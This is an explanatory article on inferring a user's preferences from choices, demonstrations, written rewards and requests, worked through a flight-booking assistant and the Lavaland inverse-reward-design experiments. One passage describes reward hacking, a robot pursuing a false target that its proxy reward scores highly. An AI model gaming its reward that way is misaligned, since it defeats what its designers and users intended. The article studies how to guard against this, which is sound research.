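# Inferring a User's Preferences from Their Choices with a Language Model

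## Choices, preferences and the inference procedure in outline

Preference inference means working out what a person favours from what they do. Economists and psychologists have long done this with statistical models that assign a number to each feature of an option. Language models can instead describe the inferred preferences in ordinary language, such as "avoids early departures". An assistant that books flights or drafts emails can use these descriptions to predict what its user will choose next, and rewrite them when a prediction is wrong.

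A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how input becomes output, to reduce the prediction error, as Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026). The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a prompt as any input, such as text or an image, that an AI system processes to generate an output. Instructions and examples in a prompt can set the model a new task without changing its weights, so nobody has to retrain a personal assistant's model each time one user's tastes become clearer.

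*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) includes a prompt for inferring a user's preferences. It assigns the model the role of a specialist in extracting preferences, supplies the user's dialogue history and gives a rule of thumb that the user prefers values they frequently chose in the past. This rule doesn't account for the alternatives the user had. If a route has only one flight a day, at 10:00, always taking it reveals nothing about which departure times the user prefers. For preference inference, a choice is an observed selection among known options, or an action that can be compared with others the user could have taken.

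An assistant can observe a user's choices, but it can only attribute preferences to the user to explain them. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over what it means to attribute a preference to someone. Many economists treat a preference as only a pattern in choices. On this view, X is at least as good as Y for someone who picks X when Y is also available. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions that also depend on beliefs. For example, a traveller who dislikes long layovers may choose a flight that has one because they falsely believe it doesn't.

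The available options can also change what a choice means. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would take it if there were also an orange. A record of her choices that left out the orange would make her look inconsistent.

The same entry distinguishes total preferences, which hold all things considered, from partial preferences, which concern one aspect such as cost. A choice between two flights expresses a total preference. A preference statement is one sentence about what the user favours or avoids, and it usually expresses a partial preference. The assistant's preference set is its current list of these statements for a user. Reaching a decision from the set requires combining the statements and resolving conflicts between them.

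The evidence can be a pairwise comparison, in which the user picks one of two options, or a demonstration, in which the user or an expert does the task. Much of the earlier work turns such evidence into a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome or course of action a number for the system to maximise. A reward function for flights might subtract one point for every dollar of the fare and 50 points for a stop. Learning from demonstrations and inverse reward design are both ways to infer what people want when nobody can reliably write down a reward function.

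The standard link between pairwise comparisons and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, write φ(a) for a list of numbers that describes option a, and θ for the weights that a person puts on those numbers. The probability that the person takes a over a′ is then

P(a over a′) = σ(θ · (φ(a) − φ(a′))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The formula uses only the differences between the options, and real options tend to differ in many ways, so one choice rarely determines the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes and probably did not care that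 Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing built into the standard model favours the first explanation. Language models, however, tend to give the sensible reason when prompted to explain a choice in words.

### Four flight choices

Suppose an assistant has the following record of one user's bookings. The times are departure times, and each row shows the only two flights on offer.

| Choice | First option | Second option | The user takes |
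|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180, one stop, 06:00 | $240, nonstop, 10:00 | Second |
| 2 | $200, nonstop, 06:00 | $260, one stop, 11:00 | Second |
| 3 | $150, one stop, 10:00 | $210, nonstop, 10:30 | First |
| 4 | $170, nonstop, 06:30 | $420, nonstop, 10:00 | First |

Choice 1 on its own could reflect a preference for nonstop flights, a dislike of leaving at six, or both. Counting how often the user picks each feature does not help much. The user takes the more expensive flight in two of the four choices and a nonstop flight in two. Three of the four chosen flights leave at ten or later, so under the frequency rule the user would prefer late departures, yet in choice 4 the user accepts 06:30. A good answer has to account for what the user gave up in each row as well as what the user took.

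### The procedure, once through

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the steps that follow. The inferring model is the language model that proposes and revises preference statements. It starts from a choice and suggests what might explain it. After choice 1, for example, it might propose "prefers nonstop flights".

An executor then predicts the user's choice from the current preference set. The executor can be a language model, a vote over the statements in the set or a planner. Its prediction, called the candidate behaviour, is what the assistant would do under that set. For choice 2, the set's single statement, "prefers nonstop flights", leads to the $200 flight at 06:00, but the user took the $260 flight with a stop.

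In the next step, called refinement, the inferring model receives the candidate behaviour and the user's actual choice, and rewrites the set of preferences to explain the difference. In this example, it might add "avoids early departures". If the two had matched, the model could have left the set unchanged.

A statement the model writes to explain one surprise may fit only that surprise. The assistant therefore splits compound statements into components that each make a single claim, tests every component against several of the user's past choices, and drops the components that lack support. Two measures help with this validation step. Coverage is the share of choices to which a statement applies, and accuracy is the share of those choices that it predicts correctly. Pruning also merges statements that repeat each other, which keeps the set short enough to read.

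The surviving preferences go back to the executor for the next booking, and the loop repeats. Several different sets of preferences may still explain the record equally well, so an assistant can keep more than one and give each a probability. These probabilities, updated on the evidence, form the posterior.

Researchers test the procedure by checking its predictions against held-out choices, which are choices not used during inference. Many experiments also replace the person with a simulated user, a language model or program that acts on a known preference profile, so that researchers can compare the inferred preferences with the true ones.

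### Why infer instead of asking

A stated preference is one the user puts into words, and an inferred preference is one the assistant attributes to the user because of what the user chose. Economists call inferred preferences "revealed". *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "explicit" and "implicit" for much the same distinction. People leave out a great deal when asked for their preferences, although asking looks simpler than inferring.

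In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books a nonrefundable itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Household instructions also leave out details. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to "prepare an apple". The agent still has to decide whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. People differ on these details and seldom mention them.

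Ellis and Huang also measured how much people can convey in writing. Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, with money at stake. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Each then predicted 13 new choices by the same person. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions was right 71% of the time. With no information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time. Two earlier choices from the more difficult or revealing pairs were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did from the written instructions.

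The three-point gap is modest, and the instructions worked better for 28% of participants. When Claude wrote a description from the same 13 choices, predictions from that description reached 73%, statistically level with predictions from the choices themselves. A written description can evidently convey most of the information, but participants had trouble writing one that did. The quality of the writer also matters, since descriptions by another model, GPT-5.4, reached only 71%. Participants also could not tell which approach suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% handed their decisions to that agent, a share the study could not distinguish from chance.

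Stated preferences predict people's ratings less well when they are abstract. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it. Specific requests were more informative. When someone's written feedback had asked for briefer replies, length did less to raise that person's ratings, even if the request came from an earlier conversation.

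In the same study, personal information of any kind improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole population improved it by 1.11 points. Participants did differ in stable ways, but their individual weights were hard to estimate from a median of six conversations each.

People still have some insight into their own motives. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had put on each attribute. The correlation between reported weights and weights fitted to the choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute,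 which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Errors in self-reports can also be systematic. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who relied on very few features but reported relatively more as relevant.

Differences in conditions explain much of the disagreement. Morris's participants reported on attributes that the experimenters had listed, right after using them a hundred times, whereas Chen's participants rated broad qualities before seeing any responses. A traveller instructing an assistant is closer to Chen's participants, and must also think up the relevant attributes. Inference is most useful for preferences the traveller doesn't mention. When the assistant does ask, a concrete question about a recent choice should get a better answer than a general question about priorities.

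### Why sentences instead of hidden weights

If an assistant records its inferences in words, the user can correct them. For example, a user who reads "avoids early departures" can reply that they turned down the 06:00 flight only because it clashed with a school run. An assistant could also store its inferences as numbers, but these would be much harder to correct. In the experiments of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the underlying software describes each option with 4,096 numbers, and a preference model can learn a weight for each. No user could look through a list of those weights and object to one.

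Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether such corrections help. They used a language model to find ten nameable dimensions of preference in each domain, such as emotional depth for films, and restricted the preference model to those ten. About 450 people then each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between films. Compared with using ten random directions in the same vector space, using the named dimensions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

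After each choice, some participants also saw the inferences the model would draw from it and could edit them. On dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences added a further 4.5 points, and moving them along a five-level scale added 2.3. On films, the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences had no reliable effect (a change of −0.7). Participants who kept or removed inferences on films still clearly preferred the summaries that took their edits into account. A user's approval of a preference statement is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what the user will do, and the statement still needs testing against choices.

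That system made its predictions from numerical weights and added the sentences for readability. The procedure outlined above relies on sentences more heavily, since the executor works from them directly. *Inferring the Unspoken* offers evidence on whether this makes plans less accurate. In simulated homes, Xu and colleagues gave models three demonstrations and a vague new instruction, then counted the edits needed to turn each model's plan into the correct one. On preferences about how to handle or store things, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.07 edits when it planned straight from the demonstrations and 2.41 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred. Telling models to infer the preference without writing it out produced much of that improvement. Writing it out added a smaller, consistent gain and left a statement that people could inspect. When the experimenters supplied the true preference,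 the average fell to 0.14 edits. The models therefore made few errors when acting on the right preference, and almost all of the remaining error on these tasks came from inferring the wrong one.

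## Learning goals from demonstrations and from flawed reward functions

An assistant with a record of a user's bookings could learn to copy them, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: an engineer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model, and adjusts it until its actions match the expert's as closely as possible. The trained model is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to estimate the reward function that would explain them. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward.

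Errors compound when a policy trained to copy demonstrations performs a task with many steps. A small error puts the policy in a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to err again. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The policy acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineer adds these answers to the training data and trains the policy again. This works well, but it takes up the expert's time.

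*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that how quickly the damage from copying errors grows with the number of steps depends on the training method. Researchers used to think it grew with the square of the number of steps. The paper studied copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more when it gives the expert's action less probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the damage then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. It need not grow at all if the total reward for the task also stays within a fixed range. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

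A flight booking is a single decision, so compounding errors matter little here. A reward function has a clearer advantage when the options change. Suppose a user turns down the 06:00 flight and takes the 10:00 every time. Copying that choice gives little guidance on a route with departures at 07:00 and 13:00, but a reward function that subtracts points for early departures can still rank the two. Ng and Russell, who set out the inverse problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

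People can also inspect a reward function if it is simple enough. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) argues that training a language model on expert answers teaches it to reproduce them but yields no explicit objective that anyone could examine. Its method, PARED, infers a reward over a few named features that a practitioner chooses. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) make the reward function more readable still by having a language model write it as program code. An evolutionary search improves the code until it explains the demonstrations.

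### A choice model that allows for mistakes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an expert whose behaviour is optimal. The Gradient explains their main condition for an expert who takes the same action in every state, a state being one of the situations that can arise. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's action, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. R lists the reward in each state, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

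(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The factor in front of it compares where the expert's action and the alternative lead. The condition therefore holds if the expert could never increase this long-run value by taking a different action for one step. Many reward functions satisfy the condition, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell chose among them by favouring small rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best.

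An imitator can sometimes perform well without resolving the ambiguity. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs almost as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. The algorithm matches the expert's average features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as miles driven on a motorway. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two drivers with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But matching past averages is not enough to predict which of two unfamiliar options a driver would prefer, because that depends on the weights.

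Real demonstrations also contain mistakes, and a strict optimality condition lets a single mistake rule out the true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the condition with a probability for each path ζ that a person could take:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here f_ζ lists the path's total features and θ holds the weights, so θ · f_ζ is the path's reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

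The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features in the demonstrations, and the principle selects the one that adds no further preference among paths. The algorithm adjusts the weights θ until the expected features of a path under the model match the average features of the demonstrated paths.

The predicted probabilities depend on what counts as an option. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. If the model compares whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If it applies the exponential rule at each junction, the route that branches off alone has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each, even though all three are equally good.

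Their main test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After fitting the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, the researchers predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually took, compared with 72.4% for the predicted fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. Other inverse reinforcement learning methods matched 75.3% to 77.7% of the distance on average, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning what drivers want, and less from the choice model used. All 25 drivers shared one set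 of weights, so these results are little evidence of how well the method would learn one person's tastes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the same formula to many other kinds of evidence. In their version, a person picks an option c from a set C, and a "grounding function" ψ translates each option into something the robot could do:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum over every c′ in C.

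The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person is equally likely to pick any option when β is zero, and almost always picks the best one when β is large. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the description that assumes the least about a person beyond the fact that their choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person switching off a robot. The person could have let the robot complete its plan but chose to stop it, so the robot can lower its estimate of that plan's reward. Comparisons, physical pushes, spoken commands and written reward functions can also be interpreted as choices. Each interpretation depends on a set of alternatives that the person may never have seen listed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this set can lead to a wrong reward. An assistant that records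 which flights were on offer avoids part of this problem, though the user may also have been considering the train.

### Three explanations for three bookings

Bayes' rule turns the choice model around. It gives the probability of a hypothesis r after a choice c:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r).

P(r) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis r before the choice, and P(c | r) is the likelihood, the probability of choice c if r is true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each product by their total to make the probabilities sum to one.

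In the first three choices from the earlier table of flights, the user paid more for a later nonstop flight, then paid more for a later flight with a stop, and then took the cheaper of two flights leaving at ten or later, although it had a stop. We compare three hypotheses with equal priors and assume that each choice fits the true hypothesis with probability 0.9.

| | "Prefers nonstop" | "Avoids early departures, otherwise cheaper" | "Prefers the dearer fare" |
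|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After choice 1 | 0.33 (fits) | 0.33 (fits) | 0.33 (fits) |
| After choice 2 | 0.05 (doesn't fit) | 0.47 (fits) | 0.47 (fits) |
| After choice 3 | 0.01 (doesn't fit) | 0.89 (fits) | 0.10 (doesn't fit) |

All three hypotheses predict choice 1 equally well, so it doesn't change their probabilities. Choice 2 has a likelihood of 0.1 under "prefers nonstop" and 0.9 under each of the others. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. Multiplying the likelihoods of choices 2 and 3 gives 0.01, 0.81 and 0.09, and dividing these by their sum of 0.91 gives the last row.

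The fixed 0.9 is a simplification. In the exponential model with two options, it means they differ by about 2.2 points after multiplying by β. A fuller model would let this gap vary, so that turning down a flight $5 cheaper would count for less than turning down one $200 cheaper.

Equal priors also give too much probability to an unlikely hypothesis, since few travellers prefer a fare because it is higher. If "prefers the dearer fare" had started at 0.01, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two hypotheses, "avoids early departures, otherwise cheaper" would have reached 0.88 after choice 2, one booking sooner.

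Choice 4 shows a different limitation of the update. The user took a $170 flight at 06:30 over a $420 flight at 10:00, both nonstop, which contradicts both the leading hypothesis and "prefers the more expensive fare". "Prefers nonstop" does not favor either flight, so we give the choice a likelihood of 0.5 under that hypothesis. The leading hypothesis then falls only to 0.85, because the update can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses on the list. A better explanation, which would include a limit on what the user will pay to avoid an early start, has to come from another source.

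### A written reward as evidence

Instead of demonstrating a task, a designer can write a reward function and let the system learn to maximise it. *RDA* (2026) defines the reward design problem as the search for a reward function that leads a learning system to behave as instructed. In practice, designers leave things out of the reward function, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so a system always optimises a proxy instead.

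*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines what a system should infer from a reward function when it allows for the possibility that the function is flawed. In the paper's running example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects the ground to be grass or dirt, and writes a reward function that favours dirt paths over grass. She doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

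Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their true standards, in the environment they had in mind. Alice's reward function worked well on grass and dirt. A reward function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her leaving lava out is no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

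Inverse reward design treats the original environment as part of the evidence. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that once the true reward is known, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. That assumption suits studying what can go wrong when a system optimises a proxy, but it leaves out the link between proxy and environment that inverse reward design uses to find which parts of a proxy can be trusted.

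In the formal version, w* stands for the weights of the true reward and w̃ for those of the proxy. M̃ is the training environment, meaning its states, its actions and their effects, without any reward. The designer expects the robot to follow a trajectory ξ, a sequence of states and actions, with features φ(ξ) and with a probability that depends on w̃ and M̃. Writing φ̃ for the average features of this expected behaviour, the likelihood of the proxy is

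P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

This is the exponential choice model again, with the designer choosing among proxies. The product w* · φ̃ is the true reward that the robot would earn on average in training by optimising w̃, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a candidate w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w).

The normalising constant Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ′ is the average behaviour that the proxy would produce. Because of this constant, a candidate that scores all behaviour highly gets no special support from the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced.

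Computing Z̃(w) exactly is rarely possible, because there may be infinitely many proxies and finding the behaviour for just one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, works out the behaviour for each and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the behaviour that w itself would produce.

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

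Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

With this constant, the likelihood becomes the maximum entropy model's probability of a trajectory with features φ̃, raised to the power β, which is the likelihood of β independent demonstrations with those features. The robot can therefore plan with Alice's reward function in the training environment, record the features of the resulting behaviour, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A better designer has a higher β, so her reward function counts as more demonstrations, but all of them take place on grass and dirt.

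The formulas also show why the weight on lava remains uncertain. Every training trajectory has a lava count of zero, so changing the lava weight changes neither w · φ̃ nor the normalising constant. The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior.

This method takes its inspiration from pragmatics, in which listeners interpret words by considering what else the speaker could have said. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red," for example, usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In inverse reward design, Alice is the speaker, and the alternatives are the other reward functions she could have written.

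### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared how often a robot that optimised the proxy literally crossed lava with how often robots that inferred a posterior and then planned cautiously did.

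One simple version tested for side effects, the harm a system does because its designer forgot to mention something. The robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the proxy's weight for lava was meaningless because the training terrain had no lava. A robot that took the proxy literally could walk over lava. The robot with the posterior went around it, because it had inferred that any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour in training.

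Another simple version tested for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way the designer would reject. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Because the readings had always matched in training, the training behaviour determined only the sum of the two sensors' weights for "target", not how to divide it between them. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for a false target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

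In both versions, the inference reduced contact with lava. But a robot with a built-in lava indicator already has a feature whose reward it can be uncertain about, and a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to provide one. The harder experiments removed the indicator, and each terrain type instead produced a noisy list of 50 numbers. The designer's intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer turned these values into a proxy either by fitting a linear reward directly to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain, or by training a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attaching the values to its labels.

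When the reward was fitted directly to the raw numbers, the results were much like those of the simple experiments. The robot avoided lava although it had no label for it, because many reward functions that fit the training behaviour equally well gave those unfamiliar readings a low score. Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and that one error could attract the robot. Inference was also harder because the training behaviour came from planning on terrain the classifier had already labelled, and those labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The robot therefore had to both find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

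Fixed labels could mislead a flight assistant in a similar way. If it stores flights only as "cheap" or "expensive" and "early" or "late", it cannot detect that an itinerary with a 30-hour layover is unlike anything the user has bought, so the model inferring the user's preferences needs the original flight details.

### Planning when the reward is uncertain

Inferring a posterior is only half of the method. If the robot then maximises the average reward over the posterior, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a set of possible weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the path with the best worst case:

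ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ).

Suppose an assistant cannot tell whether its user dislikes overnight flights. It gives equal probability to the user not minding them and to the user being willing to pay $200 more to avoid one. An overnight flight costs $100 and a daytime flight costs $220. If the assistant adds the average value of the dislike, $100, to the overnight fare, the total is $200, so it buys the overnight flight. A cautious assistant that plans for the worst case adds the full $200, which brings the total to $300, so it buys the daytime flight.

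For a path with many steps, the robot can take the worst case once for the whole path, or separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more pessimistic, since the robot can assume a different reward function for each cell, and it was much more robust in Lavaland. A single sampled reward function is unlikely to give a low reward to every type of terrain, but a set of samples will probably include a low reward for each type.

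A cautious robot also needs a reference point for measuring rewards. Adding the same amount to a feature for every option doesn't change which option has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the best worst-case reward. If one option has all its features set to zero, its reward is zero under every set of weights, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative has a positive reward under all of them. The researchers tried measuring rewards relative to the starting state, to the average features from training, and to the other available trajectories. The training average did best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. A robot with that reference point tends to fall back on familiar behaviour. Similarly, a flight assistant would book something like the user's usual flight when it had too little evidence to choose.

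The main drawback is that a worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar options even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. A cautious flight assistant would likewise pass over a new direct train that its user would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer than by avoiding everything unfamiliar.

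They also list several technical limits. The inference has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. It can recover only reward functions that the prior allows, and their prior allowed only weighted sums of features. If the robot had described terrain by its colour values, even the best weighted sum might have been far from the true reward. They assumed that designers' errors are independent, and they tested no human designers. Real omissions are probably not independent, because people tend to leave out whatever they take for granted and so may leave the same gap in every instruction they write.

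### Asking about options the user would reject

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took up the idea of asking, and gave the example of a flight-shopping assistant. Its user, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward function that subtracts one point per dollar, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a five-point penalty for a stop, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She hasn't penalised overnight flights because the assistant has never wrongly picked one, and in the next search it buys a cheap overnight flight.

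Inverse reward design on its own would not have fixed this. It would identify the $7 flight as the best in the original list but leave the weight on overnight flights open, because knowing someone's favourite reveals little about how they would rank the rest. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the assistant offer Alice a choice between two reward functions, neither of which penalises stops. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she picks the reward function that leads to the $8 one, because avoiding a night in the air is worth $3 to her and the daytime flight costs only $2 more. Her choice gives the assistant information about overnight flights that it could not get from knowing her favourite.

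The method picks the question whose answer has the highest expected information about the true reward. It subtracts the uncertainty due to noise in Alice's answer, so it avoids questions whose options she would rate almost equally. She can compare a handful of complete reward functions, or set the weights for one or two features while the others stay fixed. She can answer either kind of question by looking at the behaviour each option produces.

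In simulations, each environment had 100 flights described by 20 features, and the designer answered 20 questions. The researchers measured regret, the reward the assistant loses on new flights by not choosing the best one. Even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than the original method after as few as five answers, and actively chosen ones reduced regret substantially further. The questions could use simple weighted sums even when the true reward included interactions between features, because the inference depends only on the behaviour each reward function produces.

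These results might be worse with real people. The simulated designer's answers came from the same exponential formula that the inference used, with the same value of β, so the assistant had an exactly correct model of her mistakes. The researchers also assumed that she would answer long lists of options as carefully as short ones. They describe the method as "generally overkill" for one-step problems like buying a flight. The method also can't learn what someone thinks of a feature that never varies in the training environment. If none of the listed flights leaves overnight, comparing them can't reveal what Alice thinks of overnight flights.

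### What users say as evidence

Users rarely write reward functions, but they do tell assistants what they want. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried, et al., 2022) studies what these requests reveal about users' preferences beyond the action requested. If a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the most expensive, a system that uses only the choice of flight may infer that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered, but doesn't show whether the user would rather pay less.

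Their model combines two reasons for saying something. A speaker wants to get the right flight now, and may also want to describe their preferences for later. With u for the utterance, θ for the user's weights and M for the flights on offer, the probability of the utterance is

P(u | θ, M) = α P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ).

P_action is the probability of choosing those words to pick out the best flight in the current list. P_reward is the probability of choosing them to describe the preferences themselves, regardless of which flights are available. α sets how much the speaker cares about the current booking, and Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. Bayes' rule then updates the estimate of θ after each request.

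To test the model, the researchers paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One worker received eight hidden weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops, and had to describe the best of three flights to a partner acting as the assistant. The partner could then guess the best flight in later rounds or ask for another description. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. The researchers evaluated the model on the 91 highest-scoring games, using its estimated weights to pick the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

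The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A version that used only the flights people referred to reached 52.8%, and a version that used only their descriptions of preferences reached 57.8%. The descriptions were more useful than the flights, and adding the flights gave a small improvement. A system given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and nothing about the others, would score 60.2%.

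Descriptions were most useful early in a game, when there were few of them, because people mentioned their strongest preferences first and then repeated them. The flights people asked for became relatively more useful later because they kept adding evidence about features people hadn't mentioned. A system that always used the better of the two sources in each round would have reached 62.9%. Choosing the better source is hard because someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be identifying one flight on the screen.

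The participants described preferences that had been assigned to them as numbers, and the evaluation used the pairs who communicated best. Everyday users may be vaguer, but they also have ordinary tastes that a system could anticipate. The experiment used the same prior for every combination of weights, so its inferences could not take into account that most people like lower fares.

### From weights to sentences

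Most of this reasoning works without numerical weights. The hypotheses in the three-flight calculation were already sentences, and the update needed only the probability of each choice if the sentence were true. An executor can supply that probability by predicting what someone with that preference would choose. Using sentences also relaxes one of Lavaland's constraints, because nobody has to fix the list of features in advance. A language model can add "avoids very long layovers" to the hypotheses when such a layover first appears. But a sentence usually doesn't specify how much the user would give up to satisfy the preference. "Avoids early departures" leaves open whether the user would pay $60 or $250 for a later flight, and choices 2 and 4 depend on that difference.

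An instruction can serve as a proxy reward in the sense of inverse reward design. The traveller who asked an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and got an extremely long layover, probably had ordinary itineraries in mind. Among those, "the cheapest" and "the cheapest with a bearable layover" would usually be the same flight, so the instruction is about equally good evidence for both readings. When the cheapest itinerary has a 30-hour layover, the two readings pick out different flights, and the agent has a reason to ask before it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

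The same goes for a general statement such as "I prefer nonstop flights". If the user said it while looking at fares $20 apart, it is good evidence about small price differences but weak evidence about a $300 difference. To interpret it this way later, the assistant has to store the statement with the fares the user was looking at.

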